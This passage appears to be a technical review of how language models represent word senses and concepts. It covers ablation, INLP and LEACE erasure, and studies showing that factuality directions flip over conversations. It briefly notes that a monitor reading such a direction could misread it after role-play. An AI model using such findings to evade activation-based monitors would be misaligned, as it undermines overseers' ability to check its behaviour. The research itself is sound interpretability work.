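The two uses moved apart and then partly back together. Words with related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the device, followed nearly the same course. Meanwhile, the next-word predictions that Scott and colleagues read off each layer grew steadily more different. The layer that best separated the senses in their study varied between model families, so no single layer is generally the right place to look for a sense. *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also reports marked differences between models.

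The distances are hard to interpret as differences of sense. One pair of sentences is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In the first sentence, the only context available at "bank" is "The", so the distance measures the effect of different preceding words. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These distances were much smaller, between 0.11 and 0.22 in Llama. But the reordered sentences contain the same words. A stronger control would have compared a word used in the same sense in two unrelated sentences.

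The late convergence is also uncertain for GPT-2. Scott and colleagues did not correct for the cone, and Ethayarajh found that it narrows sharply in those same late layers, which would bring any two vectors closer together. Scott and colleagues reply that later work found the cone narrowest in the middle layers of such models, where their own measured distances were largest.

To test whether the late activations still carried the distinction, Scott and colleagues replaced a word's activation in one sentence with its activation from the other. In GPT-2, swaps in late layers reproduced about 97% of the source sentence's ten most likely next words, compared with 34% for swaps in early layers. This near-complete transfer suggests that they read the prediction at the swapped position. If so, a high figure in the last layers is almost guaranteed, because the model computes the prediction from that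 activation. The swaps do show that two vectors separated by a modest angle can produce very different predictions. As Scott and colleagues acknowledge, the swaps do not show whether a linear probe could read the sense at each layer, which matters because ablation needs a linear direction.

### Shared word or shared meaning?

Two uses of a word may share something because they are the same word or because they mean similar things, and none of these studies separates the two causes. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tried to separate them in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* They started with the polysemantic neuron. If one neuron responds to "bank" in both the sense of a lender and the sense of a riverside, researchers may conclude that the model has compressed two unrelated concepts into it. The neuron could instead be responding to the word "bank".

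They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as lender, twice | "bank" as lender and as riverside |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of mostly 1960s texts in which people have marked the dictionary sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses and about ten sentences per sense. They recorded the neurons inside the MLP at the ambiguous word. These neurons are the entries of a longer list that the MLP computes before adding its result to the residual stream, and GPT-2 has 3,072 of them per layer. They measured the overlap between the two recordings by cosine similarity and two other measures, and all three gave the same ordering.

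Overlap was highest when both word and meaning matched and lowest when neither did. The interesting comparison is between the other two cases. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa summarize this in a "lexical contribution ratio":

R = (P − Y) / (B − N)

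P is the average overlap for the same word with different meanings, Y for synonyms, B when both word and meaning match, and N when neither matches.

The ratio becomes easier to interpret if word and meaning contribute separately. Let w be the extra overlap from sharing a word and m the extra from sharing a meaning. Then P = N + w, Y = N + m and B = N + w + m, so

R = (w − m) / (w + m)

The word's share of the extra overlap, w/(w + m), is (1 + R)/2. A ratio of 1 means that the word accounts for all of it, but a ratio of 0 means only that word and meaning contribute equally. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%. The other models for which Ait Hou and Hwa give figures by layer also started high and declined:

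| Model | First layer | Lowest layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT-base | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, averaged 0.45 over its 80 layers. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the test in three models with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences. The ratios in GPT-2 were higher, from 0.98 down to 0.57. The share depends heavily on the words and texts, but the word itself dominated in both collections.

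Some of this dominance comes from the lookup vector. The ratio is 0.71 when calculated from GPT-2's lookup vectors alone, before any layer has acted. Ait Hou and Hwa point out that the first layer's ratio exceeds the lookup-vector ratio in every left-to-right model they checked, and conclude that the models do more than pass the word's identity along. In GPT-2, though, the excess is 0.02, and the ratio is below 0.71 in every later layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, the ratio is below its starting value even in the first layer. The simplest description is that the senses inherit a large common part and that the layers gradually reduce its relative size.

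Several features of the design could make the word look more important than it is. Few synonyms are exact, so the synonym pairs probably understate the effect of shared meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym, although the rest behaved similarly on the comparisons that didn't need one. Verbs made up 62% of the words, and the context that settles a verb's sense often comes after it. Two senses of a verb may therefore look alike in a left-to-right model because the model has not yet processed that context. The ratio did not vary significantly with the word's position in the sentence, which suggests that this problem is limited. BERT, which also processes the following words, showed the same ordering.

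The assumption that word and meaning contribute separately is also only approximately true. Ait Hou and Hwa found an interaction below 0.04 in every model and called it small. In one of their analyses of GPT-2, however, P exceeded Y by 0.119 and the ratio was 0.65, so the range from N to B was about 0.18. An interaction close to 0.04 would be more than a fifth of that range.

### Neurons that distinguish senses and neurons that don't

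Ait Hou and Hwa next looked at individual neurons. For each word, they divided the difference between a neuron's average activation on the two senses by its typical variation within a sense:

selectivity = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

A neuron counted as sense-selective for the word if its selectivity exceeded 2, and as sense-blind if its selectivity was below 0.5 and it was more active than the median neuron. In the smaller models, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer were sense-selective.

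Even that figure may be too high for some words. If activations follow a normal distribution, a neuron that does not distinguish between the senses would pass the threshold by chance about 1.3% of the time with five sentences per sense, the minimum in the study. With ten sentences per sense, close to the average, the rate falls to about 0.03%.

A second classification, which used no sense labels, picked out neurons that responded consistently to one word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67% of these "form detectors" were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. Consistent with this, linear classifiers identified the sense 91% of the time from selective neurons, 69% from random ones and 42% from blind ones, which is no better than guessing. The high score for selective neurons is partly inevitable because they were chosen for how well they separate the senses.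 The results for word identity are more informative, since the word could be identified about 85% of the time from every group. Word identity is spread widely through the network, including the neurons that distinguish senses.

To see whether the distinction mattered for the model's behaviour, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of chosen neurons at the ambiguous word with their average over the whole dataset, in all layers at once. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model predicts the text less well. Specificity is the size of the difference between the changes for the two senses:

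| Neurons replaced | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |

This is one of the few experiments that remove something from a language model and then test each sense of a word separately. The evidence is most convincing for sense B, where replacing the selective neurons clearly hurt that sense and barely affected the other. The result for sense A is much weaker, because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity of the same sentences by 0.64, more than the 0.55 from replacing the selective ones. Random neurons also had a higher specificity than sense-blind ones, so the low specificity of sense-blind neurons may mean only that replacing them has little effect.

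The advantage of selective neurons was also smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing selective neurons changed predictions three to five times as much as replacing blind or random neurons. In models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

Sense-blind neurons, taken together, still contain information about a word's sense. In another test, Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to identify the senses of 20 nouns from different groups of GPT-2's neurons. Accuracy was 89.8% with the most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% with all neurons and 83.6% with the sense-blind neurons. Many small preferences can evidently add up to a clear signal, as small differences across many dimensions did for "bark" in BERT.

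### Removing the shared word form

The same study includes an experiment similar to directional ablation. For 62 words with synonyms, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted the average activation for the synonym from the average for the word. The two words mean roughly the same thing, so the difference should mostly reflect the word form. They then found the perpendicular directions along which these differences varied most and projected the leading ones out of the neurons' activations.

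Removing 20 directions, under 1% of the dimensions, reduced the gap between P and Y from 0.119 to 0.047 in GPT-2 and from 0.097 to 0.033 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The ratio R fell by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap, so that sharing a meaning produced more overlap than sharing a word.

The published breakdown of this result is inconsistent. For 20 directions in GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa report that same-word overlap rose by 0.019 and synonym overlap fell by 0.054, but those changes would have widened the gap between the two. The numbers fit if both signs are reversed, which is also more plausible because removing the differences between words and their synonyms should make synonyms more alike. For the words that supplied the directions, this happens almost by construction, since their 62 difference vectors span at most 62 dimensions and the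 strongest version of the edit removed 50.

The experiment shows that much of what separates a word from its synonyms lies in relatively few directions. Ait Hou and Hwa measured the overlap between activations after the projection, but did not report whether losing these directions made the model worse at understanding or predicting text.

They tested a practical use of the neuron groups with ROME, a method that edits an MLP's weights to change what a model predicts about something. The aim was to change the prediction for one sense of a word without changing it for the other. Edits scored 0.519 for selectivity with ordinary ROME, 0.540 when restricted to sense-selective neurons, and 0.512 when restricted to blind neurons. The improvement is statistically reliable (p = 0.002) but only 4%, so knowing which neurons distinguish the senses, at least by this criterion, did little to protect the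 other sense.

### Is the shared part expendable?

Ait Hou and Hwa accept that neurons which respond to every sense of a word probably hold a representation from before disambiguation, but they object to counting those neurons as evidence of superposition. About 57% of the pairs of ambiguous-word inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word form. But their correction, which they describe as conservative, reclassified only 6.5% of such neurons in one GPT-2 layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They found a similar mixing of senses in sparse autoencoders.

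An early representation of the word is useful even if it doesn't distinguish the word's senses. The model can use "river" to settle the meaning of "bank" only if it also has the information that the word is "bank", because "river" would indicate a different meaning for "mouth" or "bed". Removing the shared part early in the model could therefore harm every sense. The small effect of replacing 142 blind neurons does not rule this out, since the other neurons also carry the word's identity and could compensate.

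These findings may not carry over to directional ablation. None of the nine models is newer than 2023, and the causal experiments did not include the largest. The study also classifies neurons inside the MLP, whereas ablation usually deletes a direction in the residual stream, to which all the neurons in a layer and all the attention heads contribute. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same ordering of overlaps in the attention heads' outputs, so the residual stream very likely contains a large shared component as well. But a direction there can separate the senses even when it combines thousands of neurons that each look sense-blind, or fail to separate them when it combines sense-selective neurons whose selectivity cancels out. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of each deleted direction belongs to the shared component.

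## When does removing a direction damage another sense?

Deleting a direction also removes any part of a harmless sense's activation that lies along it. A three-dimensional example of a word with two senses shows where this part comes from and how its size depends on the texts used to find the direction.

### A word as form plus sense

Suppose the activation at an ambiguous word is a sum of a form part, which is the same in every use, and a sense part, which context adds. Ait Hou and Hwa found that word and meaning contribute almost separately to the overlap between activations, so a sum is a reasonable first approximation. Let "kill" have the form part (3, 0, 0), the benign sense of stopping a program (0, 2, 0), and the harmful sense (0, 0, 2). The two activations are then

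benign = (3, 2, 0)

harmful = (3, 0, 2)

Each has a squared length of 9 + 4 = 13, and the form part makes up 69% of it. These numbers are invented, but their lexical contribution ratio, (9 − 4)/13 = 0.38, is within the range of GPT-2's layers.

### Comparing harmful uses with unrelated text

Someone who wants a "killing" direction might compare harmful uses of the word with unrelated text. If the unrelated text has a mean of zero, the difference in means is (3, 0, 2), which is the whole harmful activation, including its form component. Scaled to length one, this direction has a dot product of 9/√13 with the benign activation. Projecting it out leaves (0.92, 2, −1.38) and removes 48% of the benign activation's squared length (81/13 ≈ 6.2 out of 13).

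The coordinate for the benign sense is still 2, but the form coordinate drops from 3 to 0.92, and the harmful coordinate moves from 0 to −1.38, a value that neither use of the word had before. Whether this matters depends on what later layers do with the activation. If a later computation takes a weighted sum w·h, deleting v changes the result by −(h·v)(v·w). This change is zero if either h or w has no component along v. A computation that uses only the benign coordinate would therefore be unaffected, while one that uses the form coordinate to identify the word as "kill" would receive less than a third of the usual signal.

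Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments on single words are consistent with this. For "match", replacing sense-blind neurons in one layer changed predictions for both senses by almost the same amount. Replacing sense-selective neurons was 5.5 times as targeted for "match" and 12 times as targeted for "light". As in their larger test, though, the sense-blind neurons may simply have had little effect.

Better comparison texts reduce the damage. If half of them are benign uses of "kill" and half are unrelated, the direction becomes (1.5, −1, 2), and deleting it removes 7% of the benign activation instead of 48%. The loss falls to zero when about 69% of the comparison texts are benign uses, then rises to 15% when all of them are. Using several harmful words also helps. If ten words share the same harmful sense but have perpendicular form parts, averaging over them shrinks each form part to a tenth of its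 length, and deleting the resulting direction removes only about 1% of a benign "kill" activation.

In real models, the part of a difference that comes from word form can easily outweigh the rest. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, subtracted the activations of paired prompts in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and translated the differences into vocabulary. Subtracting "The cold dog was" from "The hot dog was" gave words about food, and the reverse gave words about animals. Another pair contrasted reading a novel with watching a lecture. When both prompts ended in the same adjective, the difference had a length of 3 to 5 at the first layer, and words about literature and teaching emerged clearly by the middle layers. When one ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", the length was about 30, and fragments such as "ly" and "ers" dominated until the last few layers. The two near-synonyms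 produced a far larger difference than the two situations did. Tuomi did not delete any of these differences, but a direction from texts where only the harmful set has "kill" at the measured position would have the same problem.

The word itself is only one such confound. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as others, and warns that imbalances can remain even after researchers balance the data.

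### Comparing the two senses with each other

Subtracting benign uses of "kill" from harmful ones cancels the form part exactly and gives a direction proportional to (0, −1, 1). *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls a comparison between opposing values "bipolar" and one between presence and absence "unipolar". For positive sentiment, "This film is wonderful" minus "This film is awful" is bipolar, while subtracting "This film lasts two hours" instead is unipolar. The direction for "kill" in the previous example was unipolar, and this one is bipolar.

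Deleting the bipolar direction turns both activations into (3, 1, 1), so nothing at this token distinguishes stopping a program from ending a life. Yet each activation loses only 15% of its squared length. Deleting the unipolar direction removed 48% and left the two uses easy to tell apart, so the loss in squared length can be a misleading measure of damage.

| Direction deleted | Benign (3, 2, 0) becomes | Harmful (3, 0, 2) becomes | Benign squared length lost |
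|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 2) | (0.92, 2, −1.38) | (0, 0, 0) | 48% |
| (0, −1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) | 15% |
| (0, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 0% |

Affine editing avoids the problem in the second row. It sets the component along (0, −1, 1) to its average over benign uses instead of deleting it. The benign activation stays at (3, 2, 0), and the harmful one becomes (3, 2, 0) as well, so the model would treat every "kill" as the harmless kind. But the edit damages a third sense. If "kill time" has a dimension of its own, with activation (3, 0, 0, 2), it has no component along the deleted direction, so plain ablation would leave it unchanged. The affine edit moves it to (3, 1, −1, 2), adding some of the programming sense and the opposite of the violent one. It shifts every other word in the text that has no component along the direction in the same way.

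The direction in the last row, (0, 0, 1), is the one we want, but no simple comparison yields it for a word with only two senses. With more senses, averaging helps. If the comparison texts cover k benign senses equally, and all the sense parts are perpendicular and of equal length, deleting the resulting direction removes 1/(k(k + 1)) of each benign sense part's squared length, which is a half for one benign sense, a sixth for two and a thirtieth for five. Tuomi uses the same principle to isolate the edible meaning of "hot dog", comparing it with an angry dog, a small dog and a pet dog so that the incidental differences average out.

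### When the senses themselves overlap

So far the sense parts have been perpendicular. If their cosine is c, removing even the ideal direction, that of the harmful sense part alone, also removes a fraction c² of the benign sense part's squared length, whatever the sign of c. That fraction is 9% for a cosine of 0.3 and 64% for a cosine of 0.8.

Related senses are likely to have a higher c than unrelated ones, so deleting the harmful part of "kill" should damage "kill a process" more than deleting the lending part of "bank" damages the riverside sense. If the two sense parts have equal lengths, deleting the bipolar direction (the difference between them) removes less from each as c rises. The share removed is (1 − c)/2, which is only 10% at a cosine of 0.8, but the deletion still makes the two senses identical.

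Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured a many-dimensional version of c² for broader concepts. They represented each concept by 20 directions instead of one, fitted to 100 pairs of opposing sentences, and calculated how much of one concept's directions would remain after deleting another's. In five models, deleting the sentiment directions would leave 67% to 78% of the squared length of the directions for expressions of depression, and the same holds in reverse. Deleting the directions for political leaning would leave 82% to 97% of the sentiment or depression directions. Two random sets of 20 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.5%, so even a 3% loss is well above chance. They calculated these percentages from the angles between the directions and did not test what the models could still do after a deletion. The percentages are also averages over 20 directions,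 some of which may lose much more.

### Deleting until no classifier works

Jiang had to delete one direction after another because some information survived a single deletion. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) had already turned this repeated deletion into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a new linear classifier on the edited activations, then projects out the directions that classifier uses. If the property has two values, each round removes one direction. The rounds end when no such classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

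A property is "linearly guarded" if no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess would. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for words with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. A transformer's own layers are nonlinear, so they might also be able to use the remaining information.

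Each round of INLP deletes one or more directions perpendicular to those already deleted, so the damage to a benign activation accumulates. *LEACE* repeated an earlier experiment that used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After twenty rounds had deleted 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common label. The same paper cites theory and experiments showing that INLP damages useful parts of the activation that are perpendicular to the concept, and reports that applying INLP at many layers makes a model output gibberish.

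In the "kill" example, a classifier trained on the two senses would find the direction (0, −1, 1). INLP would remove it and stop after one round, leaving both activations at (3, 1, 1). This fully meets INLP's criterion for success, but it also makes the benign sense indistinguishable from the harmful one.

### The smallest edit that guards a concept

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, builds on the fact that a property is linearly guarded if and only if the activations have the same mean for every value of the property. The average of a linear score over a group of activations with the same value equals the score at the group's mean, so if the means are equal, every linear score has the same average in every group. Guardedness is defined using convex losses, for which spreading predictions around their average never reduces the expected loss, so a linear classifier can do no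 better than a constant guess.

For a property with two values, deleting the difference in means δ is therefore enough. Ordinary difference-in-means ablation already deletes δ on the texts used to find the direction. INLP needs so many rounds because a classifier's weights may not be parallel to δ.

LEACE chooses, among all affine edits that guard the concept, the one that changes the activations least on average, measured by squared distance. In the two-value case, its formula reduces to

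h' = h − s(h)δ

s(h) = [δ·Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ·Σ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is their covariance, which measures how much they vary in each direction and which variations go together. Like ablation, LEACE moves an activation along δ, but it calculates how far using Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely for other reasons. It also moves activations towards the overall mean instead of towards zero.

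The method used to remove a concept makes a large difference to a model's general ability. *LEACE* removed part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B and measured how many bits the model needed to predict each byte of text. The figure rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that can give the same guarantee but does not adjust for correlations between features. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. Part of speech is a very broad property, though, and the paper calls for tests on much narrower concepts, which would include a single word sense.

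### Why the rare sense pays

Removing a direction can change activations little on average but still change a rare sense a lot. Suppose "kill" is harmful in 99% of the texts used for fitting and benign in 1%. The mean of all uses is then 0.99 × (3, 0, 2) + 0.01 × (3, 2, 0) = (3, 0.02, 1.98). LEACE moves activations towards the overall mean, so both senses end up there. The harmful sense hardly moves, while the benign sense ends up almost exactly where the harmful sense started.

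| | Ordinary ablation | LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Both senses become | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 0.02, 1.98) |
| Squared change to the benign sense | 2 | 7.84 |
| Squared change to the harmful sense | 2 | 0.0008 |
| Average squared change | 2 | 0.08 |

LEACE's average change is 25 times smaller than that of ordinary ablation, but its change to the benign sense is almost four times larger. If the proportions of the two senses in the fitting texts were reversed, LEACE would make the rare harmful sense almost benign, which is what the researcher wanted. Which sense LEACE changes more depends on how often each appears in those texts.

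The guarantee of equal means also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier can fail to recover gender across a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses alone. Gaps between the group means can cancel when they point in opposite directions. If a sense makes up 1% of both groups, its gap can be 99 times as large as the gap in the rest of the data, in the opposite direction, and the overall means will still be equal. Ravfogel and colleagues address this by training each round's classifier within a single profession chosen at random.

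In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies only slightly reduced a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions, from 79.3% to 77.3%. The difference between men and women in how often it correctly identified a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased representations. A linear classifier could thus still treat men and women in the same profession differently, although gender was guarded overall.

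He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. If the erased property is associated with another property that must stay linearly readable, no edit can guard the erased property both overall and within each group. The argument is easy to follow for "kill". Suppose that 80% of harmful texts and 20% of harmless texts contain the word. After the edit, let some linear score be a higher for texts with the word, plus g if the text is harmful. The average score is 0.8a + g for harmful texts and 0.2a for harmless ones. Guarding harmfulness overall makes these equal, so

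g = −0.6a

To keep any signal that the word is "kill", the model needs a nonzero a, which makes g nonzero too. Harmful texts containing "kill" must then score lower than harmless texts containing it. The edit has overcorrected for the word, and a classifier limited to these texts could still separate the word's harmful and harmless uses.

He and colleagues tested this on images instead of text. They applied LEACE to 85 pairs of facial attributes in four image models, and in every model the erased attribute stayed detectable within groups. They also used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes from representations of hospital X-rays while trying to keep the diagnosis of collapsed lung. The tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Across all patients, the erasure looked successful, because a classifier working from the edited representations detected tubes less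 well than one could by guessing from the diagnosis alone. LEACE also made a linear classifier for the diagnosis less accurate. A variant that equalizes the means within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy and left about as much information about the tubes within groups.

Applying that variant to the uses of one word would not protect its benign sense. The senses of "kill" again become indistinguishable to a linear classifier when their means are equal. In the earlier example, the ideal edit deletes (0, 0, 1) and leaves (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0). A linear classifier can still separate these perfectly, so the edit fails the test of guardedness. An edit that passes the test without changing the benign average must make the average harmful use equal to it. Guardedness is suitable for hiding a property, such as an applicant's gender, but it is the wrong target for removing one sense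 of a word while keeping another.

### Moral, grammatical and economic "good"

Removing a shared part could help if the model relies on it where it shouldn't. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found something like this for three kinds of good: a good deed, a good sentence and a valuable object. The derivation doesn't account for this, because it treats any loss of a shared part as damage.

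They wrote 17 sentences describing actions, from donating a kidney to planning an attack on a crowd, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. A second set used the same actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Morality was therefore almost unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second. About 41 people rated each sentence in the first set on each scale, and their ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

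Several models confused moral value with grammatical correctness and economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with people's grammar ratings, but also 0.45 with people's morality ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, it gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", which contains an error. Its estimates of an object's value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality and only 0.30 with the logarithm of the price. Grammar and price, however, hardly affected its moral ratings. Some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost none of this confusion.

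Cho and colleagues then computed a morality direction in the open models, using the difference in means between 48 good and 48 bad actions, and computed directions for grammar and economic value in a similar way. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the test sentences' components along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of 0.75. For morality and economic value, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one.

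The intervention was not an ordinary deletion. Subtracting the component along the direction once did not give reliable results on the validation tasks, so Cho and colleagues subtracted it twice:

h' = h − 2(h·v)v

This "double ablation" reverses the component instead of setting it to zero. Applied to the bipolar direction for "kill", it would turn (3, 2, 0) into (3, 0, 2) and vice versa, swapping the two senses. It also preserves every distance between activations, so a retrained classifier could recover as much as before. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reversing a model's information about morality, not of removing it.

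In Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the morality direction at every token, one layer at a time, lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. The correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also came closer to people's in the middle layers, though the effect varied from layer to layer. Control ratings of animal size, temperature and wetness did not change consistently. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B gave similar results.

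By these measures, the intervention repaired a confusion more than it harmed the other two kinds of value. Why reversing the component would have this effect is less clear. Suppose the model's price estimate is the true price signal plus k times the moral signal. If all of the moral signal came through the edited direction, reversing it would replace k with −k, and the estimate would be just as wrong in the opposite way. An improvement makes sense if the moral signal reaches the estimate by several routes. Let k = k₁ + k₂, where k₁ comes through the edited direction and k₂ through everything else. Reversal changes the sum to k₂ − k₁, which is closer to zero whenever k₁ and k₂ have the same sign. This would also explain why moral ratings still agreed fairly well with people's after the edit, and why subtracting the component only once had a weaker effect. If so, the repair came from two errors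 cancelling, and it would depend on their relative sizes in each model and layer.

The economic test was also much better at detecting a repair than at detecting damage, because the 0.55 comes from the best layer and a correlation that starts at 0.20 has little room to fall. The grammar ratings started much higher, so they are stronger evidence that the intervention spared another kind of value.

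None of the three tasks tested the senses of the word "good" in context. Cho and colleagues suspect that its many uses in training text led the models to represent different kinds of value in similar ways. The confusion was present before instruction tuning, which is consistent with that explanation, but they did not vary how the training text used the word. They argue that superposition is not the cause because the confusion was no smaller in larger models. The data also fit poorly with the suggestion that models simply give unusual text lower ratings, because morality and grammar ratings still had a correlation of 0.40 when the sentences were matched for how predictable they were to the model.

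Also, any influence of morality on price or grammar was necessarily a mistake in these sentences. In ordinary text, different kinds of value are often related. For example, a reviewer may mention both that a product is well made and that the company treats its workers well. A shared representation of "good" might be useful there, and removing it could make the same model worse.

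## Does a direction keep its meaning when the context changes?

The calculations for "kill" used the same directions for its form and its senses in every text. If the violent sense has one direction in crime reports and another in chats about video games, a direction fitted on the crime reports will not match that sense in the chats. Most research on this question studies the truth of statements rather than the senses of words. Truth is a property of whole statements, so the results apply to word senses only by analogy. But they do test what Braun calls universality, the assumption that a concept has the same direction in every context. Deleting a word sense depends on the same assumption.

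### A factuality direction over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They assembled yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "Yes" and "No" correct equally often. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer. A logistic regression trained on 90% of the questions gave a "factuality" direction that separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

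They then asked questions at different points in a conversation and calculated a margin score:

margin = sum over all questions q of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here a⁺ is the correct answer, a⁻ the incorrect one, and φ the classifier's raw score. If the correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the conversation swaps those scores, the question adds −3, and the classifier labels the incorrect answer as correct.

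The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers follow. The announcement alone greatly reduced the margin, and the examples made it negative. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B, though more noisily.

This may be because the direction tracked the answer the assistant was expected to give, which in ordinary chats is also the correct one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set and fitted a new direction that had to pick out the factual answer in both settings.

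The new direction also flipped. They replayed two existing conversations to Gemma as if it had written the assistant's side. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin was negative for questions about its topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", but roughly unchanged for generic questions. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

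The model's answers changed too. The table gives its accuracy:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Generic knowledge was not completely stable, since accuracy on identity questions such as "Are you a large language model?" fell to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. The topic-specific sets may also be small, as the percentages are consistent with only 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras.

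In another test, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange in which the assistant criticizes its earlier answers moved the margin part of the way back, but unexpectedly lowered the margin for generic questions too.

Stories had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the one under test becomes conscious. Model size also mattered, with weaker flips in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and little change in the 4-billion-parameter one, possibly because the smaller model makes less use of context.

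Lampinen and colleagues needed a different direction to test steering, because the first one is measured after the answer. They fitted one at the token just before the answer, where it predicts "yes" or "no". With no prior conversation, steering along this direction made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it answer "no" more often. Steering worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so success in one long context does not guarantee success in another.

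The experiments cover few concepts. They also cover few conversations, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. Lampinen and colleagues have not established how the flips happen. The steering test does not show that the original factuality direction influences answers, because it used a different direction at a different token.

### Three explanations for the flips

The direction itself may change meaning, so that the side that stood for "factual" at the start of the conversation stands for "not factual" at the end. A monitor that reads the direction would then need a new interpretation for each context.

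Lampinen and colleagues favour a second explanation, that the model is playing a role. This fits the rapid swings in the argument and the weak effect of stories, which don't ask the model to play anyone. It also fits the finding that replayed conversations work about as well as the model's own. The direction could even keep a single meaning, such as "true according to the character who is speaking".

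But playing a role does not always cause a flip. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements that the person would have rejected. The prompted model took on the right identity in every test, but the two kinds of falsehood stayed close together along a truth direction, with only a small shift in favour of the believed ones. The conversations in Lampinen and colleagues' study may have had more effect because the assistant had made the claims over many turns.

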